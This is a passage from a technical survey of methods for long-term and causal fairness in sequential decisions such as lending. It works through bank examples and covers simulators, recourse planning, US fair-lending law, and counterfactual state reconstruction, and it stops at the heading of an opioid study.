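2. They train a generative adversarial network, which consists of two competing neural networks. One generates artificial applicant histories, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The generator starts from a person's first-round features. It then produces each new set of features from the previous decision, S, random noise and a memory of earlier rounds. An additional penalty keeps the distribution of artificial histories close to the real one.
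3. They replace the old decision rule in the simulator with a new classifier, and train it to balance accuracy, long-term fairness and per-round fairness. The simulator itself stays fixed. After each small adjustment to the classifier, they simulate the applicants again, a gradual form of the repeated retraining described earlier.

The bank needs enough data on the decisions the new classifier might make. If the old officers never lent to people with poor credit, their records contain no data on the effects of such loans, and the simulator has to extrapolate. The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that features keep changing by the same rules.

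The long-term measure is the 1-Wasserstein distance described earlier, which the program approximates with a quantity that is cheaper to compute. Hu and colleagues' Proposition 1 contains the earlier bound on the approval gap and a second bound, on the violation of equal opportunity:

(l_f + l_g) × d / P(y),

where d is the distance, l_f and l_g are the steepness of the classifier and of the true outcome, and P(y) is the share of people who qualify.

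This second bound requires the groups to have equal shares of qualified people. If repayment depended only on whether credit is good or poor, the shares would be equal only once the credit gap had closed. If credit were measured on a finer scale, the groups could have equal repayment rates but different distributions of credit. Both bounds also assume a classifier that ignores S. The method only penalises the use of S, so the proposition may not apply to the classifier it produces.

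### Tests on rounds 1–10 and 10–19

Hu and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of 10,000 people over ten rounds. One simulated bank loans with six features per applicant. The other began with real Taiwanese credit card records and simulated the later rounds. They compared the new classifier with an unconstrained neural network, versions constrained to demographic parity or equal opportunity, and Hu and Zhang's method, which was given the true equations.

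In the first test, the classifiers made all decisions in rounds 1 to 10. The new method matched or improved on Hu and Zhang's for both kinds of fairness, and did much better than the other three. Those three were more accurate, but their unfairness showed no clear downward trend. The second test kept the first ten rounds of history and introduced the new classifiers at round 10, with a horizon at round 19. This is closer to a real bank's situation, since a bank cannot change its old decisions. The results were similar.

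However, both tests used the learned simulator to evaluate the classifiers as well as to train the new one. A mistake in the simulator would therefore affect training and evaluation in the same way, so the evaluation could not reveal it.

Suppose the second bank's simulator gives people with poor credit a 0.6 chance of good credit after a loan, when the true chance is 0.5. The bank keeps its usual rule for s+ and looks for a rule for s− that closes the gap in round 2. In the simulator, the gap closes if the bank approves everyone in s− with good credit and 68% of those with poor credit. With real applicants, the same rule leaves a gap of 2.8 points.

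The evaluation may also have put Hu and Zhang's method at a disadvantage, because the method was trained on the equations that generated the data but tested on the learned simulator. The researchers could have used those equations to test every method. The accuracy figures are also weak, because they measure agreement with the classifier from phase 1, which imitates the old decisions. If the old officers discriminated, a classifier that corrected their discrimination would appear less accurate.

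### Helping applicants instead of changing decisions

A classifier cannot alter the paths that bypass its decisions, but other interventions can. Gumucio and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness*, leave the classifier unchanged and recommend steps that applicants can take to improve their features, an approach called algorithmic recourse. In hiring, the recommended step might be a training course that helps a rejected candidate qualify for the next vacancy.

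At the second bank, credit counselling could do the same. If it helped half of the people in each group who had poor credit in round 1 to reach good credit, the share with good credit would rise from 70% to 85% in s+ and from 50% to 75% in s−. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 10, even though the counsellors treated both groups alike, because a larger share of s− had poor credit and needed the help.

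Gumucio and Zhang's method, SCARF, plans such help over several rounds within a fixed total budget. It has four parts:

- A fixed classifier, which does not see S, makes the decisions.
- A generative network like that of Hu and colleagues simulates how features develop.
- A second network uses a causal graph to estimate how a change in one feature affects others. For example, more income might also increase savings.
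- A planning network takes a person's initial features and produces a sequence of recommended changes.

The planner learns to reduce three losses, which measure the gap in approval rates in each round, the distance between the groups' features, and how far people are from approval. The per-round constraint is demographic parity, so it does not distinguish fair paths from unfair ones.

Gumucio and Zhang prove that spreading the budget over time is never worse than spending it all at the end, if further help to a person has diminishing returns. For example, if the benefit of help is the square root of the amount spent, spending 16 units at once gives a benefit of 4, while spending 4 units in each of four rounds gives 8. But the proof also assumes that a person's features stay the same in any round without help. This assumption excludes the feedback the method is meant to address, since a loan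 or refusal could never change anyone's credit by itself.

The experiments compared SCARF with five other methods on a simulated dataset and on the Taiwanese credit data. On the simulated data, a classifier constrained to demographic parity had the smallest approval gaps at first, but the groups' features quickly diverged. SCARF's approval gaps were slightly larger at first but nearly as small by the end, and it reduced the differences in features. The Taiwanese data showed a similar pattern. Larger budgets reduced both kinds of unfairness in later rounds.

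On the simulated data, SCARF's average accuracy was 0.86, compared with 0.84 for a method that changes the classifier to give rejected people in both groups equal chances of improving. The difference is small relative to the variation between runs. The results come from learned simulators and assume that everyone carries out the recommendations.

SCARF may also move the conflict from loan decisions to the help each group receives. Its objective rewards equal outcomes but does not require equal help, so the planner can close the gap by spending more on one group. The per-round constraint on loans does not measure this difference in spending.

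### What US law permits

Hu and colleagues cite the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* as a reason to limit the use of S. The ruling ended the use of race as a factor in university admissions. Lending falls under a different law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which already forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. Under that Act, a bank would struggle to defend approving 93% of one racial group if it would have approved only 50% of the same people had they belonged to another.

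On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that changes how it applies the Act and makes a group preference even harder to justify. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) reports that the rule rejects the "effects test", under which a neutral practice can be discriminatory because of its results. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders can use to reach underserved groups. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who is eligible for these programmes.

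The legal position is not settled. The rule was due to start on 21 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warned that courts might not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority. They did not seek a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

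If the rule stands, the Act will support a limit on the direct effect of S but give a bank little reason to close an inherited gap. The effects test was the most natural legal basis for objecting to a classifier that ignores S but preserves such a gap. A bank could still choose a classifier that ignores S and narrows the gap, or offer counselling to everyone with poor credit. Neither would use S in decisions about individuals, although choosing a classifier because of its effect on racial groups may itself raise legal questions.

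### Whether causally fair policies are worse for everyone

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, object to path-specific constraints even for single decisions. They prove that a policy satisfying such a constraint is almost always strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that there is another policy within the budget that every stakeholder they consider would prefer. "Almost always" is used in the technical sense that the exceptions make up a negligible part of all possible populations.

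Their main example is a college that considers only race and test scores. Race affects scores through educational opportunities, and the college counts that path as unfair. If the constraint applies to each combination of race and score, the college must admit everyone with the same probability.

The proof starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission. Their chance must equal the average chance of the people they might have been if race had changed along the unfair path. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does. If these applicants could have had any score in the other group, everyone in that group must also have the highest chance, and the same reasoning then applies from that group back to the first.

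The second bank would face the same result, and have to hold a lottery, if it counted the path through credit as unfair and required fairness at each credit level. Suppose the groups are equal in size, the bank can lend to half of all applicants, and 90% of borrowers with good credit and 50% of those with poor credit repay. Under a lottery, 74% of borrowers would repay and s− would get half the loans. The bank could instead lend to everyone in s− with good credit and a few of its members with poor credit, then give the remaining loans to members of s+ with good credit. If s− got 52% of the loans this way, 89% of borrowers would repay. Anyone who cares about repayment, lending to s− or both would prefer this to the lottery.

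The general theorem has several conditions:

- Each person receives one decision, from a fixed population, and the decision does not affect other people.
- The decision-maker has a limited budget.
- Stakeholders can disagree about diversity, but they must rank applicants within each group in the same order and agree on whose approval is worthwhile.
- The value of approving a person, and of approving the same person with S switched along the unfair paths, must vary continuously and not be tied too closely together.

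The last condition excludes an important case. Suppose credit is continuous, repayment depends only on credit, and only the direct arrow from S is unfair. Switching S then changes nothing that predicts repayment, so each of the two values exactly determines the other. A bank that ignores S and lends to the applicants with the best credit satisfies the constraint and maximises repayment, so a stakeholder who cares only about repayment would not prefer any other policy. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to constraints on paths through features than to a ban on the direct use of S.

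The theorem also does not automatically carry over to repeated decisions, because a loan then has later effects that stakeholders may value differently. At the second bank, a loan improves later credit more for people with poor credit than for people with good credit. The theorem requires stakeholders to rank applicants in the same order, but here someone who cares about repayment would lend to people with good credit first, while someone who cares about future credit would lend to people with poor credit first.

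In the example, the lottery leaves 62% of all applicants with good credit in round 2, compared with 60% under the alternative. No policy within the budget beats the lottery on both repayment and future credit, so the lottery is no longer strongly dominated. But it is still wasteful for anyone who also wants more loans to go to s−. The bank could make the same number of loans at each credit level and give more of them to s− without affecting total repayment or the overall share with good credit in round 2, but it would have to use S directly.

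## Planning a fair policy over a sequence of decisions

The methods described so far train one classifier and use it in every round. A bank can also plan a separate rule for each round, so that this year's decision takes account of what the bank could do next year. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2018) adds path-specific constraints to this kind of planning.

Nabi and colleagues' main example is a hotline for reports of child abuse. A screener decides whether to send a caseworker. The later outcomes of interest are whether the authorities separate the child from the family and whether the child ends up in hospital. Nabi and colleagues treat any direct effect of race on the screener's decision as unfair, but accept an effect through facts that predict abuse. They also argue that race should not affect separation, either directly or through the screener's decision.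 A constraint on decisions alone would not ensure this, because families may still face unequal treatment after a fair screening.

The general version allows any number of decisions. For each decision and for the final outcome, the unfair effect is the influence of S along all paths except those that start with a permitted mediator.

### The nearest fair distribution

The method has three steps:

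1. Estimate the unfair effects in the existing records.
2. Find the distribution closest to the recorded one in which those effects are zero or within set limits. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.
3. Plan the policy with the best expected outcome in that distribution.

In step 2, Nabi and colleagues adjust only the models of group membership and of the permitted mediators. They don't adjust the model of decisions because the planner will choose those, or the model of outcomes because the planner can't control how people fare after a given decision.

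One way to carry out step 3 is Q-learning, which works backwards from the last decision. For that decision, it estimates the expected outcome of each option given the person's history, and picks the best option. It then does the same for the decision before, assuming the best option will be chosen at the last decision, and continues back to the first.

Real applicants' group and mediator values still follow the old, unfair distribution, a problem that *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) also discusses. Nabi and colleagues therefore hide these values from the policy, which either averages over the values people could have in the adjusted distribution or replaces the real values with random draws from it.

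This loses a lot of information. If credit is the permitted mediator at the first bank and the files contain nothing else, averaging leaves the bank unable to tell applicants apart, so it must make the same first-year decision about all of them. With random draws, two applicants with identical files could get different decisions. Nabi and colleagues acknowledge the loss and leave a better method to future work. In *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, Nabi and Benkeser (2024) later derived exact formulas that adjust the unconstrained prediction to give the best prediction under a path-specific constraint.

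### What the guarantee covers

Nabi and colleagues' proof that the unfair effects stay at zero in the adjusted distribution holds only for the old decision rule, although they state the result for any policy the planner chooses. The proof takes the expected outcome for each group and mediator value from the records, and that expectation depends on how the old decision-makers behaved. Under a new rule, the unfair effects can be nonzero.

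Suppose loan officers decide by tossing a coin. Members of s− end up with $10,000 in savings whether or not they get a loan. Members of s+ end up with $15,000 after a loan and $5,000 after a refusal. Under the coin toss both groups average $10,000, so S has no effect on average savings and the records need no adjustment. But the policy with the highest expected savings approves everyone, which puts s+ $5,000 ahead of s−. A planner can detect this gap by recomputing the effects under the new policy before adopting that policy.

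The adjustment in step 2 may also be unable to remove an unfair effect. The first bank's officers favour s+ by 20 points at both credit levels, and the direct effect is an average of those two differences, so it is 20 points however credit is distributed. Changing the distribution of mediators can bring such an average to zero only if some people experience no unfair effect or if opposite effects cancel out.

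Even so, the estimated effect can reach zero. Nabi and colleagues estimate effects by reweighting the recorded cases, with weights from the adjusted models. Suppose that half of the first bank's applicants belong to each group, but the share of s+ is 60% in the adjusted model. After reweighting so that both groups have the credit of s−, the approval rate is 0.60 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.50 for s+ and 0.40 × 0.5/0.4 = 0.50 for s−. The estimated effect is zero, although the officers still favour s+ by 20 points.

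The method also needs a correct causal graph, identifiable effects and well-specified models. *Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) criticizes the method's complex counterfactual calculations and its reliance on manipulating S, and focuses instead on what a decision-maker can achieve with the available actions.

*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022) warns that any method of blocking unfair paths can shift their influence onto permitted ones. Suppose the first bank trains a classifier to imitate its officers but does not let it use S. With groups of equal size, the classifier approves 82% of applicants with good credit and 28% of those with poor credit. This difference is 54 points, compared with 50 for the officers, because good credit is partly a sign of belonging to s+. The approval gap that runs through credit therefore grows from 10 points to 10.8.

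### Simulated decisions and pretrial detention

Nabi and colleagues first tested their method on simulated data with 5,000 people and two decisions. S changed the final outcome by 1.92 along the unfair paths. They limited this effect to between −0.1 and 0.1, and also limited the effects on both decisions. They compared Q-learning with value search, which looks for the best policy within a restricted set of rules.

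| Expected outcome | Q-learning | Value search |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy without constraints | 7.22 | 7.62 |
| Fair policy | 6.10 | 6.27 |

The fairness constraints reduced the expected outcome by 15% to 18%, but both fair policies did better than the existing decisions, which had an expected outcome of 4.82. These figures do not measure the unfair effect under the new policies, which the guarantee does not cover.

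The second test used records of 5,278 Black and white defendants with scores from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. Nabi and colleagues treated a score of 7 or more as a decision to detain the person before trial. They allowed race to affect decisions through prior convictions but not directly.

The records contain no measure of how good a decision was, so the analysis assigns its own values. Releasing someone who does not reoffend is worth 1, detaining anyone is worth −1, and releasing someone who reoffends is worth −θ. Detention is then the better choice if the risk of reoffending exceeds 2/(1 + θ), which is 67% when θ is 2 and 50% when θ is 3. For θ between 2 and 3, the fair and unconstrained policies differed, and both detained fewer people than decisions based on the scores did. For θ above 3, both detained more. For most values of θ, the fair policy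 had a smaller racial gap in detention than the unconstrained one, but did not eliminate it.

Part of the remaining gap runs through prior convictions. A conviction can reflect what a person did and how heavily the police patrolled their neighbourhood, so calling the whole path fair is questionable. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) raises the general problem that some effects along a path may be fair and others unfair. The COMPAS test also involves only one decision, so only the simulation tests planning over a sequence.

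### Equal totals over time

A final outcome is a natural target for a hotline, but borrowers also care about the loans they get along the way. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, require the groups to have the same expected total reward, with later rounds counting for less. In their lending example, the reward is getting a loan. They model lending as a Markov decision process, in which an applicant's next state depends only on the current state and decision.

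Some processes have no fair policy. If one group receives a reward in every round whatever the bank does, and the other group can never receive one, their totals can't be equal. In other cases a policy has to choose at random to be fair, for instance when one option gives the disadvantaged group too little and the other gives it too much.

Wen and colleagues simulated lending with starting scores based on US credit data, but chose several other parameters by hand. In the simulation, a refusal could make an applicant less able to repay later loans. They limited the difference between the groups' discounted average loan rates to 0.10.

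| Policy | Bank's reward | Difference in loan rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores race | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Would be fair if decisions never changed applicants | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Fair given how decisions change applicants | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Fair however applicants change | 10.00 | 0 |

Accounting for feedback brought the difference within the limit at almost no cost to the bank. The most cautious policy cost much more, because it had to offer loans at the same rate whatever an applicant's chance of repaying. A bank could start with that policy while it learns the transition probabilities.

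An appendix gives a path-specific version with income as the permitted mediator. It compares the minority group's total with the total its members would have if they belonged to the majority but kept their actual starting incomes. This permits only the effect of S on starting income, so any effect of S on income in later rounds would count as unfair.

### Direct, delayed and environment-only parts

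Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, trace a difference in total reward between groups to differences in the groups' rewards, in the policies applied to them and in the states they visit. Lear and Zhang instead separate the policy's immediate effects, its later effects and what would happen without it.

Their criterion compares the total gain in qualification that each group can expect. Let g(x, x′) be the gain when a person moves from state x to state x′. Under a policy π, the expected total from state x is the gain from the next move plus the expected total from the state it leads to:

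V(x) = Σ π(d | x) P(x′ | x, d) [g(x, x′) + V(x′)].

The sum runs over decisions d and next states x′, and both π and P may depend on S. Lear and Zhang compare this total with the totals under two imaginary policies:

- The refusal policy never approves anyone. Its total, V₀, is what people would gain from the environment alone.
- Under the mixed policy, people move between states as π would move them, but each round counts the gain they would have made after a refusal. Its total is V₁(x) = Σ P(x′ | x, refuse) g(x, x′) + Σ π(d | x) P(x′ | x, d) V₁(x′).

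The total under π then splits into the direct part V − V₁, the delayed part V₁ − V₀, and the environment-only part V₀. These always add up to V because V₁ and V₀ cancel. Subtracting each part for s− from the same part for s+ splits the disparity between the groups into direct, delayed, and environment-only parts.

The second bank provides an example with two rounds of decisions and the same transitions for both groups. Moving from poor to good credit counts as a gain of 1, and the reverse as a loss of 1. After a refusal, a person with good credit loses 0.3 on average and a person with poor credit gains 0.2. The totals for s+ are:

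1. With the usual classifier, the share with good credit goes from 70% to 68% and then 66.8%, so V is −3.2 points.
2. With the refusal policy, the share goes from 70% to 55% and then 47.5%, so V₀ is −22.5 points.
3. The mixed policy uses the shares from step 1 and the gains after a refusal. The first round gives 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.2 = −0.15 and the second gives 0.68 × (−0.3) + 0.32 × 0.2 = −0.14, so V₁ is −29 points.

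For s−, the same steps give 9.6, −7.5 and −13 points.

| Part, in percentage points | s+ | s− | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 25.8 | 22.6 | 3.2 |
| Delayed | −6.5 | −5.5 | −1.0 |
| Environment only | −22.5 | −7.5 | −15.0 |
| Total | −3.2 | 9.6 | −12.8 |

Lear and Zhang's printed formulas for the first two differences have s+ in one term where s− belongs. Taken literally, they would make the direct difference equal to the whole disparity, −12.8, and the delayed difference equal to 15, which would exactly cancel the environment-only difference.

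Loans help s+ more because the classifier approves more of its members. The delayed part is negative because the first round of loans leaves more people with good credit, and they have more to lose from a refusal in the second round. The largest part, 15 points, comes from the environment, and no policy can change it. A bank that wants a total disparity of zero has to offset it through the other two parts.

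In this example, offsetting them would be a mistake, since equal gains would preserve the original credit gap. Lear and Zhang offer a variant that avoids this by imagining an earlier round in which both groups have the same qualifications. The change from there to their actual qualifications then counts as a gain or loss. Here that adds 20 points to the difference in gains, bringing it to 7.2 points, which is the credit gap that remains after two rounds of decisions.

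### Equal treatment for equal benefit

The direct part depends on who gets loans and how much the loans help them, so it is related to benefit fairness. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) introduced this rule, which requires that people who would benefit equally from a treatment, such as a loan, have an equal chance of receiving it.

In one example, a hospital has limited capacity for cancer surgery. The expected benefit of surgery rises with the severity of the illness in the same way for men and women. The hospital satisfies benefit fairness by operating on everyone whose severity is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the men are more severely ill on average, so 75% of men and 25% of women have surgery. Of the patients who would survive only with surgery, seven eighths of the men and half of the women get it. The doctors can't identify these patients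 in advance, so they can't correct the difference directly.

A difference in benefit may itself result from discrimination. For such cases, Plecko and Bareinboim propose a stricter version, in which the decision-maker decides which paths from group to benefit count as discriminatory and removes the group's effect along those paths.

At the second bank, the direct difference of 3.2 points remains even though the classifier satisfies benefit fairness.

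### Training with both penalties

Lear and Zhang train their policy with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They maximise

profit − β₁ × change from the previous policy − β₂ × (disparity in total gain)² − β₃ × benefit unfairness.

Squaring the disparity penalises an advantage for either group. The last term compares every pair of people from different groups and multiplies the difference in their chances of approval by ε/(ε + difference in benefit). A pair with equal benefits therefore has a weight of 1. If ε is 0.01, a pair whose benefits differ by 0.1 has a weight of about 0.09. Like Hu and Zhang's, these penalties do not guarantee that either kind of unfairness stays below a limit.

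They tested the method in a simulated bank. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by one step, and defaulting lowers it by one. Scores can also drift a step up or down for reasons unrelated to the loan. In two settings, group s− starts with lower scores, and the chances of repayment come from data on two real lenders, Home Credit and Lending Club. In the third, both groups start with the same scores, but s− is more likely to drift downwards.

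Lear and Zhang define gain as the difference between the cubes of the scores, arguing that progress is harder at high levels. A step from 5 to 6 then counts 13 times as much as a step from 1 to 2, so a low-scoring group needs many more steps to match the gains of a high-scoring group.

In all three settings, Lear and Zhang's policies had a smaller disparity in gains than an unconstrained policy and two earlier methods that pursue other fairness goals. Without the benefit-fairness penalty, profit was fairly close to that of the other methods. The variant that counts starting differences, tested in the two settings with unequal starting scores, also left the groups' qualifications closer together than the other methods did. Results varied a lot between runs, so Lear and Zhang averaged over several.

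Training reduced the direct part of the disparity more than the delayed part, and a stronger benefit-fairness penalty reduced the direct part further. This is probably because changing who gets a loan affects the direct part immediately, but the delayed part only through the states that people reach later.

Deng and colleagues built a planner, InsightFair, on their principle that treatment should compensate for unfair dynamics. It learns a model of the environment and estimates whether S directly affects people's rewards or next states. If it doesn't, the planner searches only among plans that treat the groups alike once their states are nearly equal. In a simulated task of sending help to two groups, InsightFair considerably reduced the gap in total rewards but performed slightly worse overall than an unconstrained planner.

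### What a constraint on a total permits

A policy can meet a constraint on total gains while giving one group no loans for a whole round. Suppose that 60% of each group starts with good credit at the second bank, and the bank approves everyone in s+ and nobody in s− in round 1. The share with good credit rises to 74% in s+ and falls to 50% in s−. In round 2, the bank approves everyone in s− and 58% of s+, regardless of credit. In each group, 70% then have good credit, so the total gains are equal. Over the two rounds, however, members of s− received one loan each, while members of s+ averaged 1.58.

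*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with vaccines. Two countries each receive 40,000 doses over four months. If one country gets all of its doses in the first two months, the totals are equal at the end, but people in the other country have waited two months for protection.

Discounting gives early rounds more weight than late ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first round makes up 10% of Wen and colleagues' discounted average. A limit of 0.10 would therefore let a bank approve all of s+ and none of s− in the first round, as long as it approved both groups at equal rates in every later round. Fifty rounds later, a round counts for only 0.5% as much as the first, so the constraint barely restricts decisions that late, even though it formally covers infinitely many rounds.

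Alamdari and colleagues propose assessing fairness at every step, at regular intervals, or after particular events, such as each million doses delivered. The bank could, for example, limit the largest gap in cumulative loans between groups at the end of any year. This still compares group totals, whereas some other definitions test fairness for each individual at each step. The bank also has to keep a running total of loans for each group, because two applicants with the same credit today may call for different decisions depending on which group has received more loans so far.

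## Reconstructing what each person's history would have been

Equal group totals do not show how a bank would have treated a particular borrower as a member of the other group. Wang and colleagues address that individual question by changing the data an algorithm learns from. For each person and round, they estimate the features the person would have had under every value of S, with past decisions held fixed. The method has four steps:

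1. Estimate each group's average first-round features. Then fit a model that predicts the next features and the reward from S, the current features and the decision.
2. Go through each person's history from the first round to the last, and estimate the features they would have had as a member of each group.
3. Join these estimates into one longer list, the reconstructed state. Estimate the reward the person would have received in each group, and average these rewards using the groups' shares of the population.
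4. Remove S, and train any standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the reconstructed states, the actual decisions and the averaged rewards.

Only the reconstructed states matter for fairness. The averaged rewards help the algorithm find the best policy, because a policy without access to a person's group has to maximise reward across both groups.

### One borrower over two rounds

The bank has to be able to work out each person's noise from the records. It can't do this if credit is only good or poor, because many noise values lead to the same entry. Suppose instead that the bank records a credit score:

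| | s+ | s− |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in round 1 | 650 | 610 |
| Predicted score in round 2 after a refusal | 260 + 0.6 × score | 250 + 0.6 × score |

A loan adds 20 points to either prediction. A person's actual score is the average or prediction, plus noise. Under this additive noise assumption, a given noise value shifts the score by the same number of points in either group, whatever the earlier score and decision.

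A borrower from s− has a score of 630 in round 1. The bank refuses the loan, and the borrower's score in round 2 is 640. The bank reconstructs the scores this person would have had in s+:

1. The first score is 20 points above the average for s−. In s+ it would have been 650 + 20 = 670.
2. The second-round prediction for this borrower is 250 + 0.6 × 630 = 628. The actual score is 12 points higher.
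3. The prediction for a member of s+ with a score of 670 and a refusal is 260 + 0.6 × 670 = 662. Adding the same 12 points gives 674.

With the s+ score first, the reconstructed state is (670, 630) in round 1 and (674, 640) in round 2. Step 3 has to start from the reconstructed 670, because starting from the recorded 630 would give 650 instead of 674 and miss the 24 points that come from the inherited gap. The bank therefore has to process the rounds in order and keep each applicant's reconstructed scores on file once it starts using the policy.

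A classifier that ignores S and requires a score of 650 would refuse this borrower in round 2, but would have approved the same person in s+. If the bank applies the threshold to the average of the two reconstructed scores, 657, it approves the borrower in either case.

### Why every policy on the true reconstructed state is fair

Suppose the borrower had belonged to s+. The noise would still have been 20 and 12, so after the same refusal the recorded scores would be 670 and 674. The bank would then calculate that the scores in s− would have been 630 and 640. These are the same reconstructed states as before, so any policy that uses only those states would give each decision the same probability.

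Wang and colleagues' general proof uses this argument. The argument holds whatever the policy does with the reconstructed state, so the bank needs no fairness penalty and the algorithm can maximise reward. Even a rule that approved only people with an even-numbered s+ score would be counterfactually fair.

The result does not guarantee equal approval rates, because each discriminatory refusal in round 1 still lowers both of the refused person's reconstructed scores in round 2.

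Reconstruction preserves each person's noise, whereas Nabi and colleagues' averaging can leave a bank unable to tell applicants apart. Reconstruction still loses some information, because the policy can't respond to a person's actual group even when a loan would help one group more.

Wang and colleagues also prove that if features and rewards follow the same rules in every round, a policy that uses only the latest reconstructed state can do as well as any other policy that uses reconstructed histories.

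### Matching ranks instead of adding noise

The additive assumption fails if scores are more spread out in one group than in the other. Suppose first-round scores follow a bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 30 points in s+ and 60 in s−. A member of s− who scores 670 is 60 points, or one standard deviation, above the group's average and ranks above 84% of the group. Adding 60 points to the average for s+ gives 710, which would rank above 98% of s+. A score of 680 would rank above 84% of s+.

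Zhang and colleagues reconstruct the second kind of score. They assume that each feature depends on a single noise value and rises strictly with it, so a person has the same rank in either group among people with the same previous features and decision. The method finds the person's rank in their actual group and looks up the value at that rank in the other group. From the second round on, it looks among people whose previous features match the person's reconstructed ones. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues estimated 99 percentiles of each distribution to convert between ranks and values.

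Additive noise is a special case of this assumption, so rank matching works in more situations. But rank matching is harder to check. Different spreads in the two groups are evidence against additive noise but not against rank matching, which is compatible with any two continuous distributions of a single score. The records cannot show whether someone near the top of s− would also have been near the top of s+.

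Zhang and colleagues suggest judging the assumption by what the noise represents. If the feature is a patient's reported pain and the noise is the pain the patient feels, more noise plausibly always means a higher report. The assumption is less plausible if the noise includes events that help members of one group and harm members of the other. The assumption also requires that the combined effect of all the influences on a feature can be expressed as one number.

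### How reconstruction errors build up

The fairness proof applies to the true reconstructed states, but a bank has only estimates, and an error in one round affects the next. Suppose the bank overestimates the first-round average for s+ by 5 points. The borrower's reconstructed s+ score is then 5 points too high in round 1, 3 in round 2 and 1.8 in round 3, because 60% of any difference carries over to the next round.

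Zhang and colleagues bound the expected difference in round t between the decision probabilities for the two versions of a person. The bound has three parts:

- The first part comes from errors in the algorithm's estimate of how much reward each decision will bring. Reconstruction errors in the training data make this part larger.
- The second part comes from reconstruction errors while the policy is in use. It depends on the largest possible errors in states and rewards in any round up to t.
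- The third part is the chance that the estimates are too poor for the rest of the analysis to apply.

The size of the first two parts also depends on how often two decisions are almost equally good, because a small error can change the choice only in those cases.

The second part cannot shrink as t increases, because it covers every round so far. The other two parts do not depend on t. For a fixed training sample, the bound therefore stays the same or gets weaker as the rounds continue.

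The proof also shows how quickly the bound can weaken. Let Mₜ be the bound on the error in the reconstructed state in round t. Then

Mₜ = e + L × Mₜ₋₁,

where e is the new error from the estimated percentiles and ranks, and L is the largest factor by which a difference in one round's features can carry over to the next. If the first round's error is also at most e, the bound in round t is e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹). For e = 1 point, this gives:

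| Round | L = 0.6 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 26.0 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 20 | 186.7 |

The bound levels off at e/(1 − L) when L is below 1. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially and soon becomes too loose to be useful.

L can exceed 1 even if most people's scores drift towards an average, because it depends on the steepest response anywhere. For example, another lender might offer cheap credit to people with scores of at least 660. Two people with scores of 659 and 661 could then be 20 points apart a round later, which would make L at least 10. The bound is conservative, however, because it assumes the errors in every round are as large as possible and all push in the same direction.

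The earlier bound from Wang and colleagues uses a single constant for the largest reconstruction error. Zhang and colleagues point out that this may be too restrictive because the errors can accumulate over time.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with between 10 and 100 rounds, and unfairness fell slightly as the number of rounds increased. But they lengthened the training histories too, so the 100-round version had ten times as many training transitions as the 10-round version. They also averaged unfairness over all rounds. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens to unfairness in late rounds when the training sample is fixed.

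### Results in simulations

Both groups of researchers measure unfairness as the share of decisions that would change if S were different and past decisions stayed the same. A score of 0 is perfectly fair, and 1 means every decision would change. In a simulation the true counterfactuals are available, so researchers can calculate this score directly.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PyCFRL*, describe a software library for the additive method and give an example with 500 simulated people and 10 rounds. The example treats the simulated records as if they came from an unknown source, so the scores are estimates:

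| Policy | Expected total reward | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Random decisions | −1.444 | 0 |
| Uses S | 8.606 | 0.407 |
| Omits S | 8.588 | 0.446 |
| Uses reconstructed states | 7.358 | 0.042 |

Omitting S made the policy slightly less fair than using S, because S still influenced the other features. Reconstruction removed most of the unfairness but reduced the reward by about 15%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker who wants a compromise could combine the fair policy with the one that uses S.

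In Zhang and colleagues' simulations with non-additive noise, rank matching was fairer than every alternative except random decisions, and the additive method gave unstable results. With 1,000 people and 20 rounds, unfairness under rank matching was about 0.04 using linear regression to estimate percentiles and about 0.06 using neural networks. The number of percentiles mattered only when it was small. In a similar simulation with 500 people, unfairness was 0.085 with 9 percentiles, 0.044 with 99 and 0.043 with 499.

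Zhang and colleagues also deliberately violated their own assumptions, for example by letting several noise values affect a feature in ways that one number could not capture. Unfairness stayed at or below about 0.1 in some simulations and rose slowly in others. Rank matching remained among the fairest methods. It needed larger samples when each person had 20 features, probably because errors add up across features.

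### The opioid study

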